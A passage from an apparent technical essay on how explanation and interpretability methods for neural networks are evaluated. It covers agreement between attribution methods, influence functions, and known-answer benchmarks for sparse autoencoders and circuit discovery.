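Schuster and Boge propose two criteria. Explanatory robustness requires methods with the same goal to give matching explanations of the same case. If $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ are two methods' explanations of an input and its output, $z$, then

$$d\bigl(X(z),\ \phi(\hat{X}(z))\bigr) < \varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between explanations and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that depends on the context. The function $\phi$ converts one method's output into the other's format, for example by turning Shapley values into a heat map. The methods must also give different explanations of different cases, which rules out pairs that agree regardless of the case.

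Explanation method robustness applies to each method separately. Similar cases should receive similar explanations, and different cases different ones. If $s$ is the distance between two cases and $t$ is the distance between their explanations, then, with suitable tolerances,

$$s < \varepsilon \Rightarrow t < \delta, \qquad s > \varepsilon' \Rightarrow t > \delta' .$$

Schuster and Boge argue that researchers should check whether each method is reliable before comparing methods, because unreliable methods can agree by accident or for the wrong reason. For example, two methods that only trace the edges in a photograph would agree on every image. This is a realistic danger, since randomising a network's weights leaves many heat maps almost unchanged. Schuster and Boge also cite a study in which adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of heat map but not the network's prediction.

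Failing the criteria is a sensible warning sign, but correct explanations can fail them too. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, so the gradient correctly gives very different explanations of two nearly identical cases. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every input, so it is correct but fails the requirement that different cases receive different explanations. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to that requirement but expect them to be rare.

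They also insist that only methods with the same goal be compared, and would not combine an explanation of a whole model with one of a single decision. This requirement is right but not strict enough. In the fire-alarm model, occlusion and Shapley values both explain a single output but answer different questions.

Methods can also agree on a wrong answer. In the thermometer model, the gradient, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to the thermometer's error, so all three would mislead someone who wanted to know which measurements are associated with the temperature. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet both criteria are right.

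### The dispute over attention

Researchers had already used agreement as a test in a dispute about whether attention weights explain a language model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two simple attribution methods, gradient-times-input and leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time. The rankings correlated only weakly, which Jain and Wallace took as a reason to reject attention as an explanation. Others then used the same standard to defend improved versions of attention. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, changed how a network learned so that its attention matched Integrated Gradients more closely.

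Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). To check whether a model needs its attention weights, one of their tests gives every word the same weight and measures the loss of accuracy. Neely, Schouten and colleagues repeated this test on two networks in *Order in the Court* (2021). One was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions, which Jain and Wallace had also used. Its accuracy on film reviews was 87.2% with learned weights and 87.4% with equal ones. The other was DistilBERT, a small transformer, whose accuracy on a sentence-comparison task fell from 77.9% to 59.9% with equal weights. The BiLSTM's decisions hardly depend on attention, so it would not be surprising if attention explained them badly. That result would be little evidence about attention in networks that do need it.

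Neely and colleagues call judging a method by its match with established ones "agreement as evaluation". They tested it by comparing attention with five attribution methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two estimate Shapley values; Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. They applied these methods to two networks, which classified film reviews in two datasets and compared pairs of sentences in three others. For each dataset, they trained three copies of each network and explained 500 test examples per copy.

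They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If two methods rank $n$ words, and put $C$ pairs of words in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} .$$

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated rankings about 0. The table gives some of the averages from the fuller report, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022). IMDb contains film reviews, and Quora contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates.

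| Methods compared | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, Quora | BiLSTM, IMDb | BiLSTM, Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
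| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

On DistilBERT, only the first two pairs agree even moderately, and in both pairs one method builds on the other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP estimate the same kind of quantity by different procedures, but their rankings are almost unrelated. Agreement on this network therefore seems to depend more on whether the methods share mathematics than on whether they estimate the same kind of quantity.

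The BiLSTM results complicate this conclusion. LIME and Integrated Gradients work quite differently, but they agree fairly well when applied to the BiLSTM on film reviews. They hardly agree on DistilBERT, so their mathematics alone cannot explain why agreement varies between the models. A likelier reason is that the BiLSTM classifies a review by roughly adding up the contributions of separate words. Laberge and colleagues proved that several methods agree exactly when features do not interact. Tasks that compare two sentences require a network to relate words to each other, and average agreement across all methods on the BiLSTM was indeed lower for those tasks, at 0.23 compared with 0.42 for reviews.

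The averages also undermine the original argument against attention. Leaving out closely related pairs, Neely and colleagues found that the attribution methods' average agreement with each other was 0.43 on the BiLSTM but only 0.11 on DistilBERT. Attention's average agreement with them was 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. Since attention agreed with the attribution methods on DistilBERT more than they agreed with each other, anyone who rejected attention for its low correlation with these standard methods would have to reject them too.

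A low $\tau$ can also exaggerate a disagreement, because $\tau$ counts every pair of words, including those that hardly matter. In one film review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but their average correlation was 0.01. Suppose two methods agree completely about the top two words in a sentence of 20 and order the other 18 at random. Only 37 of the 190 pairs are then sure to match, so the expected $\tau$ is about 0.19.

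Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement as evaluation, because doing so assumes a single ideal ranking. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests instead, and in 2022 they also suggested checking whether explanations match human intuition in the case at hand. That check may help users choose a readable explanation, but it tests only plausibility, and a model may rely on words that no person would choose.

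### How practitioners deal with disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

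Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the overlap between two explanations' top $k$ features:

$$\text{FA} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k} .$$

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods on tables, news text and photographs. For one table, COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants with seven features, they set $k$ to 5. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and two random explanations would average 0.71. Some of the apparent agreement on COMPAS is therefore automatic.

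On the tabular data, which methods agreed is more informative than how much they agreed. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The framework of Han and colleagues predicts this, since only the first pair recovers a linear model's weights. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more on complex models because the true explanation is harder to reach. But methods that answer different questions also diverge more when a model is less linear, so the added disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the methods are less accurate.

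For photographs, agreement between methods varied with what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The two pairs use different methods as well as different features, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of feature alone matters.

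In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction. In 68% of cases, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose gradient-times-input only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

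Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about daily work described an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. Only 14 people said they had met the problem; seven had personal rules, five had no solution and two used a metric. The sample is small, but the answers suggest a practical risk that, if most people settle conflicts by choosing SHAP, its popularity could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

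### Manufacturing a consensus

Some researchers try to remove the disagreement by combining explanations. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) describes AGREE, which averages several attributions and gives more weight to methods whose explanations change smoothly between similar inputs. It also describes a simpler approach by Roy and colleagues, who report only the top features that the methods share and assign the same sign.

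In the fire alarm example, the ranking from an average depends on how many methods of each kind are included. Averaging occlusion's (0, 0, 0.3) with the Shapley values' (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), which puts the heat sensor first. Adding Integrated Gradients, which here matches the Shapley values, changes the average to (0.33, 0.33, 0.3) and puts the smoke detectors first. Adding the gradient as well, which matches occlusion, puts the heat sensor first again. For the smoke detectors, none of these averages equals either the effect of removing a detector or its Shapley value.

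In Pirie's preliminary experiments, the plain and weighted averages had the best infidelity scores among the ways of combining explanations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because infidelity is a squared error. For any attributions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$, perturbation $I$ and resulting change in output $\Delta$,

$$\Bigl(\bar{\phi}^{\top} I - \Delta\Bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl(\phi_k^{\top} I - \Delta\bigr)^2 ,$$

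where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average attribution. The average therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, even when they answer different questions. When the metric removes one alarm sensor at a time, the average of occlusion and Shapley values scores 0.042, which is half the mean of their separate scores but still worse than occlusion's 0. Pirie also reports that reducing disagreement helped to detect false alerts in data from the oil and gas industry, which is better evidence that a combined explanation can be useful.

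A more drastic solution changes the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to make accurate predictions and to have explanations that agree. Their training objective has the form

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{disagreement}} ,$$

where the second term measures how poorly the gradient correlates with Integrated Gradients, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. The share for SmoothGrad and LIME, which played no part in training, rose from 56%, little better than chance, to 79%. On electricity data, the training cost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

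Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check whether the explanations had become meaningless. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one random feature in its top five for 11.8% of cases before the new training and 9.1% after it. The explanations could therefore still separate useless features from useful ones. The check does not show whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

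The new training also made the networks more linear. Replacing the alarm's formula with $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.3x_3$ makes its explanations agree in the same way. Every method in the original comparison then gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), and the scores with all inputs on and all inputs off remain 1.3 and 0. But one smoke detector alone now produces a score of 0.5 instead of 1, so a siren that sounds above 0.5 would stay silent. The methods agree because the alarm has changed, so their agreement is no evidence about which explanation of the old alarm was right.

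Linearity probably doesn't fully explain the networks' increased agreement, since Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks similarly linear with a different technique and agreement barely increased. Training for agreement can still be worthwhile for someone who will use the new model and wants its explanations to depend less on the choice of method. But because this training rewards agreement directly, we would expect agreement to increase whether or not the explanations became more accurate.

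### Influence functions and the wrong reference

Disagreement can mislead as easily as agreement, even when one of the methods looks like the truth. Researchers have often judged influence functions, for example, against leave-one-out retraining. With $N$ training examples in all, the estimated change in the loss on a test example $z'$ when training omits the example $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z) ,$$

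where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. The estimates match retraining well for simple models such as logistic regression. For neural networks the match is often poor, and Basu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that influence functions in deep learning were fragile.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

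- **Warm start:** retraining begins again from the original starting weights, while influence functions describe changes from the trained model.
- **Proximity:** a term that makes the calculation stable also keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- **Non-convergence:** training usually stops early, so retraining can also include the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation:** the formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
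- **Solver error:** computers only approximate $H^{-1}$ for a large network.

Only the last two are errors in the ordinary sense, and in the experiments they were much smaller than the other three. The first three arise because influence functions and retraining answer different questions. Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that influence functions do answer and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

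$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\bigl(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\bigr) - \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights close to their trained values, $\theta^s$. The PBRF therefore describes a model adjusted to fit one example less well while changing as little else as possible.

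Bae and colleagues compared the estimates with all three references on images of handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
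| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments removed only 20 random examples, one at a time, so the exact figures are uncertain. The correlation between the rankings was also much lower for LeNet (0.52). But the difference between the last column and the others is too large and consistent to dismiss.

A sceptic could object that any method looks accurate if researchers define its target after seeing what it computes. Bae and colleagues answer that the PBRF is useful for some of the original purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. This is a good answer for those purposes, but the PBRF does not help predict what a company's next model would be like if it were trained without a certain author's books, because the company would train that model from scratch.

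Later researchers have not settled on one reference. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) treats leave-one-out retraining as the ideal and counts a low correlation with it as inaccuracy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges its estimates against the PBRF instead. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the effects of single examples as very noisy, which makes retraining an unreliable standard for them.

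The noise arises because the initial weights and the order of the examples vary randomly, so two training runs on identical data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as its effect on the distribution of models that training might produce. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another had a modest effect on the average but made the predictions much more variable, so either could count as the most influential. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the effect of reweighting an example throughout a long training run. This new justification for influence functions does not require the loss to have a single minimum.

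Another group of methods follows the effect of each example through the training run. *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-exact predictions of how a model's outputs change with its training data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested the approach on small language models learning mathematics. Over short stretches of 100 training steps, the predictions correlated with actual retraining at 0.86 to 0.99. But the ranking of individual blocks of training text by their effect did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, where the correlation was at most 0.09. Patterns for whole families of text, such as worked examples, did recur across runs.

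Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to check the content of influential examples instead of their exact effects. They trained language models with and without the sentences containing a certain fact or grammatical pattern, and kept the test questions that only the model trained with them got right. They then looked for the removed sentences among the ten that influence functions ranked highest. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern, but for facts the share was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly related, and some mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects. Such sentences may still have influenced the model, so a low share does not prove that the estimates were wrong.

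### When a match or a mismatch is informative

Agreement supports an explanation only if the methods have the same target, including details such as the baseline and the neighbourhood. For attribution to training data, the target may even have to include the random seed. The attributions in *MathaMAGICal* would look excellent if tested on the same training run and worthless if tested on a new one. An engineer who wants to understand one finished model needs the first test, while someone choosing data for future models needs the second.

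The methods' errors must also be independent in whatever respect the comparison is meant to check. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP could both inherit a fault in the code that computes gradients, so their agreement is little evidence that the code is correct. SmoothGrad and C-LIME provide a better check when they use the same noise, because only SmoothGrad relies on that code. But both would share any error that comes from testing the model on unrealistic inputs.

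Researchers need to check each method separately before comparing them. For LIME, they can repeat the calculation with new random samples. If two runs of LIME differ from each other as much as LIME differs from KernelSHAP, the disagreement between the methods may be sampling noise. For heat maps, randomising the model's weights is a useful first check.

If two methods have exactly the same target and disagree, at least one is wrong, even if the methods are closely related. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP cannot both accurately estimate the same Shapley values if their rankings are almost unrelated. Methods with different targets can disagree without either being wrong, but their disagreement can still reveal something about the model. All the methods in the fire-alarm table assign 0.3 to the heat sensor and differ only over the smoke detectors. An engineer who did not know the formula could take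 this as a sign that the smoke detectors interact, and could test it by switching them off together.

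## Whether tests with known answers are neutral between methods

Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong, so researchers would like to check them against a known correct explanation, which ordinary models don't provide. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that when a heat map highlights an unexpected part of an image, people cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault. In a known-answer test, researchers build the data or the model so that they know the correct explanation in advance. Someone still has to decide what that explanation should include, even though the test looks more neutral than a faithfulness metric.

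### Four ways to build an answer key

| What researchers build | What they then know |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data with chosen informative features | Which features carry information about the target |
| Images with parts that they can remove cleanly | How the model's output changes when a part is missing |
| A model trained on data with a planted shortcut | One feature that the model may rely on, and whether it does once they have removed it and checked |
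| A network compiled or trained to run a chosen program | Which internal parts carry out the program |

A planted shortcut gives the least complete answer key. Suppose researchers stamp a watermark on every training photograph of a horse. If removing the watermark changes the model's answers, an explanation that leaves out the watermark has missed something. But the model may also use the horse's legs, and the answer key doesn't cover whether an explanation is right about those.

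The same explanation can be right by one of the first two kinds of key and wrong by the other. In the thermometer model, the gradient assigns importance to the thermometer's error, so it is wrong by a key that lists what predicts the temperature and right by a key that lists what the model uses. Pattern is right by the key that lists what predicts the temperature and wrong by the other.

This could easily happen with images. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting can act as a suppressor, since a classifier may use it to correct the appearance of an object. If the answer key for a synthetic image lists only the object's pixels, a method that correctly shows the model's use of the background will score lower.

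### Removing parts of a bird

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish these two kinds of truth and choose the truth about the model. They start from FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues' 2023 dataset of artificial birds. Each bird has a beak, wings, a tail and other parts, each of which comes in several variants, and the combination determines the bird's class. Researchers find the importance of a part by applying occlusion to the whole part. They remove it, fill in the background behind it and measure the change in the model's output.

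The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing parts doesn't produce images unlike those the model was trained on, which is a problem with deletion metrics. The evaluator still has to choose which parts to remove together. In the fire alarm example, occlusion would be right under the same answer key and the Shapley values would be wrong.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to black silhouettes of the birds, to time series that trace each silhouette's outline, and to tables. The tables have three features, each with a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive when

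$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6 .$$

Removing a feature makes little sense here, so the key records how a trained network's output changes when a feature is lowered by one step. The scores below are for the five methods tested on both tables and silhouettes. "Overlap" measures how closely the attributions match the key, and a score of 1 is ideal. "Separation" measures how well they distinguish relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

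| Method | Tables, overlap | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The gradient's near-perfect score on tables is almost guaranteed, because the change over a very small step is nearly the slope times the step. A different key could easily reverse the result. For the input (1, 0.5, 1), the sum is about 0.80. Lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces it by 0.00006, and lowering $x_2$ by one step reduces it by 0.0028. If the network follows the formula smoothly, $x_2$ is therefore about 45 times as important as $x_1$ under the current key. But setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the sum to 0.30 and changes the label, while setting $x_2$ to zero reduces it only to 0.625 and leaves the label unchanged.

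In the silhouette test, LIME ranks last on overlap and first on separation, although both scores use the same answer key. It scored whole segments of the image, which separated the bird from the background but did not identify the right parts of the bird. The overlap scores also vary so much between images that the differences between methods mean little.

A method's settings also affect its results. On the time series, KernelSHAP's overlap was 0.007, against 0.52 for RISE. KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 points on the outline as a separate feature, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest as one reason for the failure. They take their results as support for the no free lunch theorem, since no method did best on every test. This was partly because the tables and the birds had different kinds of answer key.

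### Features planted in artificial activity

Sparse autoencoders have their own version of the problem. They are supposed to find the features that a language model uses internally, but nobody has a list of those features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore generated artificial activity from features they had chosen:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i .$$

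Each $f_i$ is a direction in a 100-dimensional space, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is the feature's strength. About 20 features were active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues trained four autoencoder designs on this activity and gave each one as many dictionary entries as there were features.

When all features were equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered only three of 3,200, although it reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activity. When some features were far rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, but all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

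This answer key is not neutral, because it is based on the assumption that activity is a sum of a few separate features. Sparse autoencoders are based on the same assumption, so the test should favour them if anything.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used artificial features to test the benchmarks. One popular benchmark trains a classifier on deliberately biased examples, such as a set where all the doctors are men, then switches off the autoencoder entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Because the activity was artificial, Chanin could also test a perfect dictionary made of the true features. At the benchmark's usual setting of ten entries, this dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 entries switched off, autoencoders that matched the true features more closely tended to score worse (rank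 correlation −0.64).

The sparse probing metric, which measures how well a few dictionary entries predict a concept, did better. It ranked the autoencoders in roughly the right order in most versions of the test. But Chanin warns that passing these tests does not prove that a metric is correct on real language models.

### One task for autoencoders, probes and word counts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored very different methods on the same two tasks. A language model wrote texts with and without particular concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. In the first task, methods had to detect which texts contained the concept. The score was the probability that a method rated a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In the second, methods had to steer the Gemma model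 into including the concept in its answers, which a language model rated from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activity | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
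| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |

Word counts use only the text, yet they easily beat the ordinary sparse autoencoder at detection. The answer key for detection lists what the texts contain, so a method can do well without explaining anything about the network. The steering task does depend on the network, and the autoencoder beats the probe on it. Which method is "better" therefore depends on which of the two tasks matters to the researcher.

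Much of the autoencoder's failure at detection also came from its labels. Its score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the entry. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the entries with tags that people had given to Stack Exchange posts. Steering then worked about as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model, though still not as well as prompting. They used different concepts from the original test, and prompting also did better on these, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts.

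### Networks built around a known circuit

To test methods that look for circuits, researchers can build a network whose circuit they already know. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes the procedure behind InterpBench, a collection of such networks. A programmer writes an algorithm in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights. The result looks unlike a normal network, so researchers then train a new transformer that keeps the circuit but has more ordinary weights. According to the paper, there is no known established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

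*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes one network of this type. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone an apple, the network has to supply "Mary" as the recipient. Mueller and colleagues knew which connections belonged to the circuit, so they could score how well each method ranked those connections above the rest. Guessing should score about 0.5.

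Ordinary models have no such key, so for them Mueller and colleagues used a faithfulness metric. They kept only a circuit $C$ of the full network $N$, replaced the signals on the other connections, and measured the share of the network's behaviour that remained:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for one answer over another, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every connection replaced. The final score combines circuits $C_k$ that keep different shares $k$ of the connections:

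$$\int_0^1 \bigl|1 - F(C_k)\bigr|\,dk .$$

A perfect score is 0. The table gives some of the results for the same task.

| Method | Built network (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
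| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact edge patching replaces the signal on one connection with its value for a different sentence and measures the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from gradients. A learned mask adjusts many connections together. Information flow routes keep connections whose signals resemble the receiving part's input.

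The exact method did worse than random on the built network but best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for these uneven results. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also changes connections one at a time, so it can misjudge the effect of changing several together. Occlusion has the same problem with the alarm's redundant smoke detectors.

The GPT-2 and Qwen scores also depend on choices that affect other faithfulness metrics. Methods that replaced signals with values from a different sentence beat versions that used averages, which Mueller and colleagues had expected because their metric makes the same replacement. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuits researchers find also vary with how they divide the network into parts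 and select connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods was particularly effective in a later competition on the same benchmark. The judges scored the circuits by faithfulness, so this result doesn't show that combining methods produced circuits closer to a true one.

A second part of MIB tests whether methods can find where a model represents a variable from an algorithm it supposedly runs. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question may first work out the position of the right answer. Researchers alter the internal features matched to that variable and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Averaged over layers, a method that used the algorithm to learn its features succeeded in 77% of cases on Llama 3.1. Selecting neurons succeeded in 66%, selecting sparse autoencoder features in 58%, and replacing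 the whole internal vector in 46%.

The algorithm here is only a hypothesis about how the model works. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, and every method performed at about chance level on Gemma 2. The model may not use such a variable, in which case failing to find one was the correct result.

### When several answers fit equally well

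A test with a known answer usually assumes that there is only one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its output was on when exactly one of its two inputs was on.

They first found 85 circuits that gave the right output with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had on average about 536 interpretations that fitted its activity, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

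The second search began with an algorithm. A network can compute the stairwell rule as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms, matched their steps to groups of neurons, and checked whether intervening on a step always had the same effect as intervening on its neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

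The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several rules at once reduced these numbers but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

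One could object that the first search is too lenient, because a circuit that works alone need not be the one the whole network uses. If the alarm's siren sounds above 0.5, either smoke detector is enough to set it off, so this kind of test would accept two answers. The objection is weaker against the second search, which intervenes on the whole network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all the internal states and justify leaving any part out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough.

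They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but not for someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs.

The builders of a benchmark network therefore know that it contains their circuit, but they don't necessarily know that no other circuit fits. If another does, a method could score lower for finding it.

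### From built models to trained ones

A benchmark on built models is most useful if the methods that score best on it also score best on trained models. The MIB results allow a rough check, because Mueller and colleagues scored ten methods on the same task in the built network, GPT-2 and Qwen. The ranking of methods on the built network has a rank correlation of about 0 with the GPT-2 ranking and about 0.65 with the Qwen ranking. Leaving out exact edge patching raises the correlation with GPT-2 to about 0.35.

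These numbers are weaker evidence against transfer than they seem, because the rankings on the two trained models correlate with each other at only about 0.47. The comparison also changes both the network and what the score measures. The built network's score measures whether a method found the right connections, while the other scores measure whether the circuit reproduces the output. With one built network and ten methods, the evidence neither supports nor rules out a useful degree of transfer.

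The evidence that failures carry over between artificial data and real models is better for sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) created artificial activity in which features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. Autoencoders trained on it showed several problems that researchers had already seen in real language models, including good reconstruction with poor features. This makes the artificial data more credible, but reproducing known problems is easier than predicting which new design will work best on a real model.

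Korznikov and colleagues also ran tests on real activity. They trained autoencoders in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values, and compared the best of these with fully trained ones. The partly random versions scored nearly as well on how easily their entries could be interpreted (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned something meaningful, though the results don't prove that the fully trained ones hadn't.

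### What a failure proves

A more modest defence of known-answer tests doesn't require them to be neutral. Suppose a method's supporters say that it finds a certain kind of fact, and researchers build a case in which that fact is clearly present. If the method misses it, the supporters' general claim is false, even if the case is artificial. The supporters can narrow their claim, but they can't dismiss the test as belonging to another paradigm, because it checks for the kind of fact they said the method finds.

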